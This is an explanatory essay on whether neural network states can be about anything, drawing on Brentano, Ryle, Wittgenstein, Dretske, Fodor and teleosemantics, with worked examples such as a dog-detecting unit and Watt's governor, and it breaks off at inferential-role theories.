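# Can neural network states be about anything, and what do statements about mental states say?

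## What does it mean for a state to be about something?

Intentionality is the philosophers' word for aboutness, the power of a mental state to be about or stand for something. A belief about Paris, a fear of wasps and a wish for rain all have intentionality. The word has little to do with doing things on purpose. An intention, in the everyday sense of a plan, is only one of the many states that have intentionality.

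Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality, or being about something, into modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, his account makes three claims. The first is that mental states are directed at things other than themselves. The second is that those things have "intentional inexistence", which some readers take to mean that they exist inside the mind and others that they need not exist at all. The third is that all mental states have intentionality and nothing else does. Brentano also said that no physical phenomenon shows anything like intentionality. People who think the mind is physical cannot accept this, because on their view brains are physical and have states that are about things. For them, it is an open question whether other physical systems have such states too.

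Suppose Nora believes that her front door is open and that her back door is open. Only the front door is open, so one belief is true and the other is false. The false belief is still about the back door. This is odd if aboutness is a relation like kicking, which can hold only between things that exist, because Nora has an open back door in mind and there isn't one. Brentano saw this difficulty, and in 1911 he suggested that mental reference might be only "quasi-relational".

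Philosophers now more often describe what a state is about in terms of its content. *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality* (Morgan and Piccinini, 2017) explains a state's intentional content as the condition the world must meet to satisfy the state, or as whatever fixes that condition. Nora's two beliefs have different conditions, and the world meets one of them. This account also distinguishes a false belief from a belief about something that doesn't exist. For example, the belief that Elvis is dead is true, although it is about someone who no longer exists.

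A state's content includes which object the state is about and how the state presents it. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is.

### Vehicles, propositions and attitudes

Any content needs something physical or computational to carry it, which philosophers call the vehicle. If Nora writes "the back door is open" on a slip of paper, the ink marks are the vehicle and the content is what they mean. The vehicle can have properties that the content lacks, such as a colour. Different vehicles can also carry the same content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss". In a brain the vehicle would presumably be a pattern of neural firing, and in an artificial network a pattern of numbers. Someone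 who finds such a pattern has found a candidate vehicle, but still has to show that it carries a content and what that content is.

Concepts such as *door* and *open* apply to things but are not true or false. They can be combined into a proposition, such as *the door is open*, which can be true or false. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) shows why the difference matters for AI. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and an observer could not tell which from a list of active concepts.

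Mental states can differ even when they involve the same proposition. Nora may believe that the door is open, want it to be open, or merely suppose that it is, in order to work out how cold the kitchen would get. These different relations to a proposition are called propositional attitudes, and they lead to different behaviour. Nora may go down to shut the door if she believes it is open, or to open it if she wants it open.

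Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list shows another way mental states differ. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper should change the basket, but if it doesn't match a detective's record of the purchases, the detective should change the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record because they are supposed to fit the world, and desires are like the shopper's list. Suppositions differ from beliefs too, because Nora makes no mistake by supposing something false, provided she doesn't go on to believe it.

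A researcher who found a network state with the content *the door is open* would not yet know whether the state was a belief, a goal or a hypothesis.

### Why error is the mark of content

Smoke and the word "fire" both mean fire, but in different senses. Smoke has what Paul Grice called natural meaning. In an unspoiled forest, smoke means fire only because a fire is there, and without one it would not have that meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* puts it, natural meaning "does not generate falsity". But a person can shout or think "fire" when nothing is burning, and the word or thought is then false.

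Many philosophers therefore use the possibility of error as a test: a state represents something only if it could misrepresent it. Bickhard's *Interaction and Representation* treats this as a criterion that any account of representation has to meet, and argues that the standard accounts fail it. The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 cannot be false, but the person who holds it can get sums wrong, so the test is better applied to a system's capacities than to each state on its own. Desires don't misrepresent anything either, but they can go unfulfilled, so like beliefs they have conditions that the world may fail to meet.

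Correlation does not determine when a state misrepresents something. Suppose a lamp on a panel lights whenever the circuit through a switch on Nora's back door breaks. Opening the door breaks the circuit, but so does a mouse gnawing through the wire. If the lamp stands for *the door is open*, it is wrong when the mouse breaks the circuit. But the lamp correlates even better with *the door is open or the wire is broken*, and if it stands for that, it is right. Any apparent mistake can be explained away like this by adding its cause to the list of things the signal stands for.

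Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its usual name, the disjunction problem. The standard case is an inner state that dogs usually cause and that a fox in poor light sometimes causes. Why does the state mean *dog*, which makes it false when a fox causes it, rather than the disjunction *dog or fox*, which makes it true both times? Landau and Keren (2026) add in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the state also correlates with the many steps on the causal path from a dog to the brain, including the reflected light and the image on the retina. Measuring the correlation more accurately won't help. If the state correlates perfectly with dogs, there are no errors to explain, and if it doesn't, its other causes can be added to the disjunction.

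In an essay on the philosopher John Haugeland, Adams and Maher connect the two difficulties. Recognition has a definite object and can go wrong, whereas "a response is just whatever response it is". A state can be wrong only if something settles what it is about.

The installer put the lamp there to show whether the door was open, so a light with the door shut is a false alarm. The lamp's content comes from the installer's purposes. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, in contrast with the original intentionality of the installer's own thoughts. Theories of content try to explain what could set the standard of correctness for a state when nobody has given it a purpose, such as a history of selection or how a system uses the state.

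### How a neural network works

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and the weighted connections between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the weights as measures of the connections' strength. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. For example, if a unit receives 1 and 0.5 over connections with weights 0.8 and −0.4, the total is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the rule is to pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero, the unit's output, called its activation, is 0.6.

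Designers usually arrange the units in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and each layer's activations feed the next until the last layer gives the output. In a network that classifies images, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. The activations are different for every input. The weights stay as they are once training is over. (Chalmers places attitudes that are active at a given moment in the activations and dormant ones in the weights.)

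Training sets the weights, which usually start out random. A training program runs an example through the network and computes a number, the loss, that measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts the weight accordingly. It repeats this many times with more examples. Typically nobody decides what any unit inside the network should stand for, so researchers have to investigate this afterwards.

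A language model is a network that does this with text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers. The divisions can be odd. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-3 handled "940" as one token but split "941" into "9" and "41". Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. In these blocks, a mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position draw on those at others, so the vector for "bank" can differ between a text about rivers and one about loans. At the end, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), a good model gives "sun" a high probability after "The Earth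 revolves around the ...".

The training text supplies the correct answers. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) explains that the target is a copy of the input shifted by one place, so the correct output at each position is the next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. If the next token is "sun" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. To write, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred runs.

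Neural networks mostly use distributed representation, in which many units jointly represent one item and each unit helps to represent many, rather than having one unit for doors and another for dogs. For example, a toy network with three units might have activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 for "door" and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 for "dog". The third unit has the same activation in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own, but the whole pattern does. Distributed representation also lets a network represent more items with fewer units. Ten units that are each either on or off can represent ten items if every item has its own unit, but they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) calls distributed representation essential to the way deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, handles language.

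If a network state has content, that content may be carried by a pattern across thousands of units that also help carry other contents. Researchers often look for directions in activation space, which has one dimension for each unit, and they call a direction or a unit a feature once they have interpreted it.

The word "representation" can mislead here. In machine learning, as Landau and Keren point out, it usually means any internal encoding a model can use, and engineers don't need to say what determines its content. A pattern that reliably appears with the word "door" is a representation in that sense. This doesn't settle whether the pattern is *about* doors and could be wrong about them, which is the same problem as in the lamp example.

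### Content, belief and what the caretaker said

Suppose a neural network controls the heating in an office building. Its sensors register a draught, it turns off the radiators in the hall, and the caretaker says, "The program thinks the door is open." People who argue about this remark may be arguing about whether any state inside the network has content, whether the network has beliefs, or what the caretaker's sentence means. Answering one of these questions does not automatically answer the others.

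A system might have states with content and still have no beliefs. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards water with little oxygen. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, the magnets represent the direction of that water, but the bacteria believe nothing, because they lack a rich set of representational systems and cannot learn by association. Similarly, Chalmers says that a thermostat may not have attitudes in the ordinary sense, but that it plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as a goal.

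Some philosophers would also ascribe beliefs without first looking for inner representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. Representationalists think his having this belief depends on a suitable inner representation, while dispositionalists think it depends on the pattern of what he does and would do.

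Two people who agree on every fact about the machine can still disagree about what the caretaker's sentence, "The program thinks the door is open," means. It does not mean that the door is open, because it can be true when the door is shut, just as "Nora believes the back door is open" can be true when the back door is shut.

The literature has no settled names for the possible answers, so this report uses "descriptive", "functional" and "non-descriptive". On the descriptive reading, the caretaker is reporting that the program has an internal state with the content *the door is open*. On the functional reading, the caretaker is saying that the program has the causal role or pattern of behaviour of something that believes the door is open: for example, it turns off the radiators, and would turn them on again if it received evidence that the door was shut. It doesn't matter which inner states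 produce this behaviour, but the remark still describes the program's organisation or behaviour. On the non-descriptive reading, the caretaker is doing something other than reporting, and might be giving a colleague licence to expect cold radiators or prompting someone to check the sensor.

Suppose an engineer examines the network and finds no state with the content *the door is open*, only weights that turn a sudden drop in temperature into a command to the radiators. On the descriptive reading, the caretaker was wrong. On the functional reading, the remark could still be true if the program behaves enough like a believer. On the non-descriptive reading, the discovery neither confirms nor refutes the remark, though it may give the caretaker a reason to stop talking that way.

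## Is thinking a state or a process?

"Thinks that" names a state, while "is thinking about" names a process. When the caretaker says that the program thinks the door is open, he could be describing something that lasts all night without anything happening. "Nora is thinking about the door" describes something she is doing and may stop when the phone rings. Zeno Vendler drew attention to this difference in his 1957 paper *Verbs and Times*. A man who is asleep can think that Jones is a rascal, but he can't be thinking about Jones.

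A state holds for a time, while a process unfolds and has stages. Vendler told them apart by which verb forms make sense. We can say "I am running" but not "I am knowing the answer." He also noticed that some processes, such as running a mile, have a built-in end. Someone who stops halfway has run but has not run a mile.

Eric Marcus, in *Why There Are No Token States*, uses a related test. If a bull kills Jones in the middle of the road, Jones was crossing the street but did not cross it. Believing cannot be left unfinished in this way. No ten-second part of a street-crossing is itself a street-crossing, but if Jones believes all afternoon that the end is nigh, he believes it at every moment of the afternoon.

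Whether thinking is a state or a process matters to anyone looking for content in a network, because only a state could be wholly present in the network at one instant.

### Ryle and Wittgenstein on inner processes

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that philosophers mistake words that describe dispositions for words that describe hidden events. A disposition is a tendency to do certain things in certain circumstances. A glass on a shelf is brittle because it would shatter if someone struck it, and a smoker is still a smoker between cigarettes. Ryle treated belief similarly. A skater who believes the ice is thin keeps to the edge, warns other skaters and imagines accidents. None of these actions or thoughts is the belief itself, and the skater still has the belief while asleep.

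Dispositions usually have some inner basis, as when glass is brittle because of its structure. But Owens (2014), who defends a descendant of Ryle's view, argues that ascribing a disposition to something does not pick out one of its inner states. People knew that glass was brittle long before they knew anything about its structure. If belief works like this, that favours the functional reading of the caretaker's remark.

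Ludwig Wittgenstein thought it was a mistake to assume that thinking must be some kind of process or state and leave it to later research to find out which. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he writes that we talk of processes and states and "leave their nature undecided". He thinks this seemingly harmless step commits us to a particular way of looking at the matter, because we already have a definite idea of what learning more about a process involves, which is looking inside and seeing it more clearly.

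One of Wittgenstein's examples is a person who watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and then says, "Now I can go on!" The formula *n*² + *n* − 1 may have occurred to him, or he may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may just have carried on writing. Thinking of the formula can't be the same as understanding, because someone could think of it without understanding it. Wittgenstein concludes that "understanding is not a mental process", although there are processes characteristic of it. The circumstances in which the formula occurred to the person justify him in saying he understands, and these would presumably include having learnt some algebra.

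Wittgenstein also asks how long understanding lasts. Pain can be continuous, and it makes sense to ask when it got less. But it is odd to ask someone when he stopped understanding a word, or whether he knows the whole of chess during each move.

All of this is compatible with things happening in people's heads. Wittgenstein says that denying the mental process of remembering would mean denying that anyone remembers anything. In a set of lecture notes, Hauptli (2012) interprets Wittgenstein's suspicion as directed at philosophers' talk about mental processes. Brain researchers could therefore discover a lot about what happens when people understand, without discovering what "understand" means.

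His remarks on knowing the alphabet apply more directly to networks. He says that someone who calls this knowledge a state of mind is thinking of an apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains what the person can do. But then there should be two ways to check for the state, by what the person does and by how the apparatus is built. Nobody could examine a brain closely enough to check how it is built. Engineers can read every weight in an artificial network, but they would still have to decide which arrangements of weights count as knowing the alphabet. It is hard to see how they could decide this without looking at what the network does.

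### Can beliefs be counted?

Many philosophers who think the mind is physical say that each particular belief is a particular physical state, which they call a token state. If Nora and her neighbour both believe that the door is open, there is one type of belief with two tokens, one in each head.

Helen Steward, in *The Ontology of Mind* (1997), rejects token states. She argues that philosophers of mind are seriously mistaken to treat states as particular, event-like things, and she offers another account of the causal explanations in which states appear. "Nora got up because she believed the door was open" can explain what Nora did by giving a fact about her, without mentioning an item inside her that made her legs move.

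Marcus reaches the same conclusion by asking what can be counted. If someone crosses Columbus Avenue twice, there are two crossings. But with a state, such as Jones's believing that Nixon was a genius, it is more natural to ask how long it lasted. Marcus considers the objection that people can ask how many times some jelly has been solid. He replies that they would count how many times it set, and setting is an event. Similarly, someone who says he has thought five times that his grandmother needs glasses is counting the times it occurred to him, though he may have believed it continuously for a year. For Marcus, Jones's believing something is like a chair's being red. The chair is red, but its redness isn't a further object.

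English grammar may be a poor guide to what is inside a head or a computer, and Marcus discusses a version of this objection. His argument makes it doubtful that the word "belief" names a countable inner item. But a computer running a network stores activations as lists of numbers in memory. An engineer can count these lists as Nora can count slips of paper, and a list might carry content as a slip does. Even if a list carries the content that the door is open, Steward's and Marcus's arguments make it doubtful that the list is the belief that the door is open. This distinction between carrying a content and being a belief also matters in the search for single beliefs among a network's weights.

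### Words as regions and sentences as paths

Several things in a network might carry content:

- a pattern of activations at one moment, such as the 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 that stood for "door" in the toy network with three units;
- a region of activation space, such as all the patterns close to that one;
- a path through activation space, which is the series of patterns the network goes through;
- the weights.

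People who think of thought as a state tend to favour patterns, regions or weights, while those who think of it as a process tend to favour paths. But an account of thought can include both states and processes. Kasmier, Limbaugh and Smith, in *Foundation for a Realist Ontology of Cognitive Processes*, define a representational mental process as one that creates, sustains, modifies or ends a mental representation. Their definition is meant for conscious human thought. The corresponding view of a network would be that patterns carry content and computation creates and changes the patterns.

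Jeffrey Elman's networks of the early 1990s are the classic case for regions and paths. A network that only passes numbers from input to output keeps no trace of the previous word. Elman gave his networks a memory by copying the activations of the middle, or hidden, layer after each word and feeding them back in with the next word. Networks with such a loop are called recurrent.

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in a stream of simple sentences such as "woman smash plate". Each of the 29 words in the vocabulary switched on its own input unit, so nothing in the codes made "dog" more like "cat" than like "smash". After training, Elman averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its appearances and grouped the averages by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs, and among the nouns, living things separated from objects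 and people from animals. The groupings came from which words followed which.

A word such as "boy" produced slightly different activation patterns in different sentences, but these patterns lay close together, so the word corresponds better to a region of activation space than to any single pattern.

In a 1991 paper, Elman traced whole sentences as paths through a network's states. The paths for "boy hears boy" and "boys hear boy" differed after the first word, as they had to for the network to predict "hears" after "boy" and "hear" after "boys". In *Language as a Dynamical System* (1995), he suggested that the pattern a word produces is better described as the result of processing the word than as a representation of it. On this view, each word changes the state that the earlier words left the network in.

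In Elman's networks, there is reason to doubt that a sentence's content belongs to the path. The network's next step depends only on its current hidden activations, the next word and the weights. If two sentences led by different routes to exactly the same point, the network would process everything afterwards identically. Any part of the path that still makes a difference must therefore be reflected in the current activations. The path explains how the network reached its current state, but a momentary pattern could carry everything the network has kept.

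### Judgments in activations, beliefs in weights

Philosophers distinguish occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, which can be inactive. Chalmers's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, since he holds it even when he is asleep. If he actively concludes that France has won more medals than Australia, that is an occurrent state, which he prefers to call a judgment. He uses this distinction to place active attitudes in a network's activations and inactive ones in its weights.

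The idea of an occurrent state is disputed. Steward (2016), reviewing Matthew Soteriou's book *The Mind's Construction*, explains the idea's appeal. Pain is a state a person is in, but it also goes on from moment to moment, even if it feels the same throughout. Soteriou holds that the state and the event can't be described without each other. The state obtains because of the event in, say, the person's shoulder, and the event has to be described by how it makes the person feel. Steward doubts this category, and in *Occurrent States* (2018) she argues that it is hard to explain how something occurrent could be a state. Chalmers's word "judgment" avoids part of the difficulty, since making a judgment can simply be an event.

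Chalmers's proposal fits a transformer well in simple cases. Suppose Nora asks a language model for the capital of France on Monday and again on Tuesday. If nobody uses the model in between, it has no activations, but its weights are still on a disk. Chalmers could say that the model has one standing belief throughout and makes two judgments.

It fits less well when the model gets a fact from the conversation. Suppose Nora types "My back door is open", discusses risotto for twenty minutes and then asks whether her house is secure. The model mentions the back door. Her remark didn't change any weights, because training was over. Nor did the model need to keep an active judgment about the door going while it wrote about rice. The information was in the text of the conversation, which the model can draw on at every step. (The software usually stores some of the vectors it has computed for earlier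 words, but this mostly saves time, since it could compute them again from the text.)

During the risotto discussion, the model was disposed to give the right answer about the door. That looks like a dispositional belief, but the weights alone didn't produce it. If Nora deletes the conversation, the model loses the disposition but can still tell her the capital of France. Chalmers could allow stored text to encode dispositional attitudes too, but someone would then have to say whether the text is part of the model or more like a notebook it consults.

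Saying that inactive beliefs are in the weights can also mislead. In many models, every weight is used to compute every token, including the tokens about risotto. The tendency to answer "Paris" is inactive at that point, and it belongs to the whole network, much as brittleness belongs to the whole glass.

The generated text also makes a transformer's thinking more like a process. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a calculation can extend over hundreds of runs of the network. The text and the activations change throughout, while the weights stay fixed.

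### The centrifugal governor

Tim van Gelder proposed a more radical process view in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), arguing that cognition may be continuous change in a system without representations. His example was the centrifugal governor, a device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed.

An engineer could do the same job with a device that works in steps, measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction, adjusting the steam valve and starting again. The device would need something to stand for the speed while it calculated. Watt's governor has no separate steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the valve. If it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

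Van Gelder described the arms with an equation:

θ″ = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r*θ′

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, θ′ is how fast the angle is changing, and θ″ is how fast that rate is changing. The engine's speed is ω, *n* depends on the gears, *g* is gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is the friction at the hinges. The terms on the right give the outward push from the spinning, the pull of gravity and the drag of friction.

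When the arms have settled, θ′ and θ″ are zero, and the equation reduces to cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²). Half-metre arms would settle at about 44 degrees at a spindle speed of 50 turns a minute, and at about 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute.

Van Gelder argued, for several reasons, that the angle does not represent the speed, although it seems natural to say that it does, since it follows the speed. The equations explain the governor's behaviour without the idea of representation. The angle matches the speed only when the arms have settled. If the spindle suddenly went from 50 to 60 turns a minute, the arms would still be at 44 degrees for an instant. And the speed depends on the angle, through the valve, just as the angle depends on the speed. Van Gelder thought this continuous mutual influence was too close to count as one thing representing another.

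William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. The speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added arms whose angle varies with the speed and moves the valve. The valve responds to the angle in place of the speed. An explanation that leaves this out gives the equations of motion but doesn't explain why the device works as a governor.

Bechtel seems to have the better argument here. The delay in the arms helps his case, because a gauge that lags is briefly wrong, and many philosophers think something counts as a representation only if it can be wrong. But the governor has a designer whose purposes can set the standard of correctness, as the installer's did for the lamp on Nora's panel. We can't conclude from the governor that a brain or a trained network has such a standard without a designer. Still, continuous change by itself is no reason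 to deny representation, since a smoothly changing angle could stand for a different speed at every instant.

*Cognition Without Neural Representation* (2022) takes up van Gelder's challenge for the brain. It warns against assuming that the brain contains information and representations just because a useful model of it does. The paper favours dynamical models, which describe how activity in one part of the brain influences activity in another, and borrows a comparison with tennis. A player transfers energy to the ball through the racket, and there is little point in calling this an input to the ball. The warning has less force for artificial networks because they do compute with numbers, though whether those numbers are about anything is still an open question.

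### What brain scans pick up

Neuroscientists who accept that the brain has both representations and processes can still struggle to tell which they have measured. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of the brain called voxels. To look for representations, researchers train a classifier on the pattern across many voxels and test it on new scans. If it correctly identifies whether a person was looking at a face or a place, they take the pattern to carry information about the difference. They may also check whether similar pictures produce similar patterns.

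*Representations and processes* (Coraci, 2022) uses two imaginary experiments to explain why these results are ambiguous. In one, volunteers look at photographs of two faces, and the scans show similar patterns for both. The brain may represent the faces as alike, with eyes and a mouth in the usual places, or it may be carrying out the same operation on both. Coraci thinks there is no practical difference in this case, because the operation uses the same features that make the photographs alike.

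The other experiment is about emotion, where the difference matters. If both faces are frightening, the scans may be similar because both photographs frighten the volunteers or because both show faces, and these scans don't show which. A frightening film without faces could produce the same fear, and a smiling face could share the same general features without frightening anyone.

Researchers can improve the experiment by varying the features separately, for example by using frightening and calm pictures of both faces and landscapes. If the pattern for a frightening face is closer to the pattern for a frightening landscape than to the one for a calm face, the emotional response is the more likely explanation. Researchers can also compare the scans with the volunteers' behaviour or with a computational model. Coraci doesn't think such methods fully solve the problem, because researchers also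 need a clearer account of what they mean by a representation and a process.

Artificial networks raise a similar problem, even though researchers can record every activation exactly. Two prompts may produce similar activation patterns because both mention doors or because both ask for a translation into French. Measuring the activations more precisely wouldn't show which explanation is right, but intervening on them might.

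### Dating, locating and comparing thoughts

Whether thoughts are states or processes affects whether anyone can say when a network had one. Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logging" system that lists an AI system's propositional attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning and then a judgment, held with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. If individual activation patterns carry content, a researcher could in principle date this judgment to a particular token and layer. If only a path through such patterns carries it, the log could show when the judgment started and finished, but the judgment might not be present at any moment in between, just as a person crossing a street has not yet crossed it at any moment along the way.

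It would be harder to say when the weights acquired their contents. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil learning to read aloud, who gets a few words right by accident and gradually becomes reliable. He thinks it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first, unless someone sets a definition, such as the first of fifty correct words in a row. He allows that the question could make sense for a machine that began to read once someone had connected certain wires. A neural network's training is usually more like the pupil's, because each round changes the weights slightly. Developers can save copies and test them, but they may have to choose a score at which to say that the network knows something.

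A pattern of activations has a location in the network, even if it extends over thousands of units. But if Steward and Marcus are right that a belief is not a particular item, asking where in Nora her belief is may be like asking where her height is. The parts of her brain that help to explain the belief still have locations.

Two runs of the same model are the easiest to compare, because each number in one pattern has a counterpart in the other. Two separately trained models may have different numbers of units, and the first unit in one may be unrelated to the first unit in the other. Researchers can still compare distances, such as whether "door" is closer to "window" than to "risotto" in both models. Neuroscientists use the same method to compare brain activity with behaviour. Paths can also be compared more abstractly. Galton (2012), in *The Ontology of States, Processes, and Events*,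 treats processes as abstract patterns of behaviour that actual states or events can realise, so two networks might go through the same process with different activations.

If beliefs are dispositions, as Ryle held, comparing Nora's beliefs with a language model's doesn't have to involve activations. Both would believe that Paris is the capital of France if they had enough of the relevant tendencies, even if her brain had little in common with the network.

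## What could give a network state its content?

Suppose Nora's neighbour trains a neural network to sort photographs by whether they show a dog. One unit in the middle of the network fires (has a high activation) for 95 per cent of the photographs with a dog. It also fires for 30 per cent of the photographs of lawns with no dog, perhaps because many of the dogs in the training set were standing on grass. Nobody chose what this unit would respond to. It might stand for *dog*, in which case its firing for lawns with no dog is an error. It might instead stand for *dog or lawn*, in which case that firing is correct, or it might stand for nothing.

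Theories of content are attempts to identify the facts that determine what a state represents. Chalmers finds that many of them rely on information, use or both. Information concerns what causes a state. If dogs typically make a unit fire, that is a reason to think the unit represents dogs. Use concerns the state's effects. If the network answers "dog" more often when an engineer increases the unit's activation, that is also a reason to think the unit represents dogs.

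Information seems to explain the content of perception well, but it works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, which has no typical appearance. Chalmers thinks use works better for those concepts, but use often leaves several contents possible. Many philosophers now combine the two.

### What makes the unit fire

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), give Fred Dretske's strict 1981 definition of information. A state carries the information that *p* if the probability of *p*, given the state, is 1, as long as certain background conditions hold.

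Suppose the training set had 1,000 photographs with dogs, 1,000 of lawns without dogs and 1,000 of other things. The unit fired for 950 of the dog photographs, 300 of the lawn photographs and none of the others, 1,250 in total. Given that it fired, the probability of a dog was 950/1,250 = 0.76, and the probability of a dog or a lawn was 1. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so the unit carries the information *dog or lawn*. Its firing for lawns without dogs therefore counts as correct, which is the disjunction problem again.

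Dretske's theory allows for some error, because a state gets its content during a learning period and can be wrong afterwards. If the neighbour had left the lawns out of the training set, the unit might have fired only for dogs during training and come to mean *dog*. It would then have been wrong about the first empty lawn that made it fire. But it is odd that the unit could be wrong about lawns only because the neighbour forgot to include any. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, adds that real learners make mistakes while learning and may go on improving for decades, so they rarely have a period of perfect correlation.

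A weaker definition requires only that the state make *p* more probable. The unit's firing raises the probability of a dog from 0.33 to 0.76, but it also raises the probability of a dog or a lawn from 0.67 to 1, so both qualify as its content. Choosing the content whose probability rises more would pick *dog* here. But if the training set had contained 100 dogs and 1,900 lawns, the probability of a dog would have risen only from 0.03 to 0.14, and the same rule would have picked *dog or lawn*. The unit's content would then depend on how many photographs of each sort the neighbour happened to find.

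In 1988 Dretske tried to narrow down the candidates by asking why a state controls behaviour. If a passing dog makes a unit fire, the dog is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the unit's firing leads to the answer "dog". Dretske held that learning recruits a state to control behaviour because of what the state indicates, and thereby gives it the function of indicating that thing. Buckner replies that learning often can't single out one such thing. The state that makes a bird peck may have indicated *housefly*, *fly*, *prey* and *small, dark, moving speck* to different degrees, and each was correlated with food to some extent.

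Jerry Fodor's theory bases content on how causal connections depend on one another. Zebras make people think of zebras, and so do mules painted with stripes. If zebras didn't cause such thoughts, painted mules wouldn't either, but zebras would still cause them if painted mules fooled nobody. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and on his theory it is why the thoughts are about zebras.

Whether the unit's response to lawns depends in this way on its response to dogs is determined by the network's wiring. Suppose the unit receives one signal from earlier units that respond to fur and another from units that respond to grass. If an engineer cut the first connection, lawns would still activate the unit, so Fodor's theory doesn't give it the content *dog*. Or suppose lawns activate the unit only because the earlier units respond to blurred grass as they do to fur. Its response to lawns might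 then depend on its response to dogs, but both would depend on its response to a furry texture, and it is hard to see why the content shouldn't be *furry texture*. This difficulty is less serious for Nora, who can recognise a dog by its bark, its smell or someone telling her about it, so her thoughts of dogs don't all depend on a single appearance.

### What the unit is for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even when a heart is failing. Ruth Millikan and other defenders of teleosemantic theories use functions like this to explain content. They hold that what a state represents depends on what natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it for doing. The state misrepresents when it fails to do this, just as a heart can fail to pump.

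Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to give network states functions. Weights that reduce the loss tend to survive training, as traits that help animals reproduce tend to survive in a population. Mutations are random, whereas a training program calculates which way to change each weight. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because both processes set a standard for normal and abnormal performance.

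On this theory the unit probably means *dog*. Firing for dogs pushed the network towards the right answer, and training tended to strengthen the weights responsible. The unit also fired for empty lawns, which pushed the network towards the wrong answer. Training kept the unit in spite of these cases, so they count as errors, and the unit can mean *dog* without correlating perfectly with dogs.

But the same process of selection can fit several descriptions. Frogs flick their tongues at flies, but also at small pellets, and philosophers have argued for decades about what the signal in the frog's brain represents. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, lists three proposals: *fly*, *something small, dark and moving*, and *food*. Karen Neander, who wrote about toads, asked what the state has the function of responding to, and chose *small, dark and moving*. Millikan asked what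 the systems that use the state need in order to do their jobs. A frog's stomach needs food, so on her view the signal is false when a pellet triggers it.

The dog unit has the same problem. The training program compared the network's answers only with labels that people had attached to photographs, never with dogs. If those people had also labelled toy dogs as dogs, firing for toy dogs would have reduced the loss, so perhaps the unit means *thing that the labellers call a dog*. But the labellers used the word because they saw dogs, which partly explains why the unit was useful. I think *dog* is the better answer for ordinary photographs, although teleosemantics may not settle what the unit means when the labellers were often wrong.

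The unit's job could also differ from the network's. Suppose a second unit responds to empty grass and cancels the first unit's effect. The network then gives the right answer about the lawns, and the first unit's job could be to signal *dog or lawn* for the second to correct. To find out, a researcher would have to study the connections as well as the photographs. If that evidence still doesn't settle what the unit represents, some philosophers would follow Frances Egan in treating content as a gloss that helps researchers explain a computation.

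### What follows from the unit's firing

If Nora thinks there is a dog in her garden, she can infer that an animal is there and that it may bark. According to inferential-role theories, also called conceptual-role theories, a thought's content depends on its inferential connections to other thoughts. On this view, a state that led people to expect miaowing would be a poor candidate for meaning *dog*, even if dogs caused it.

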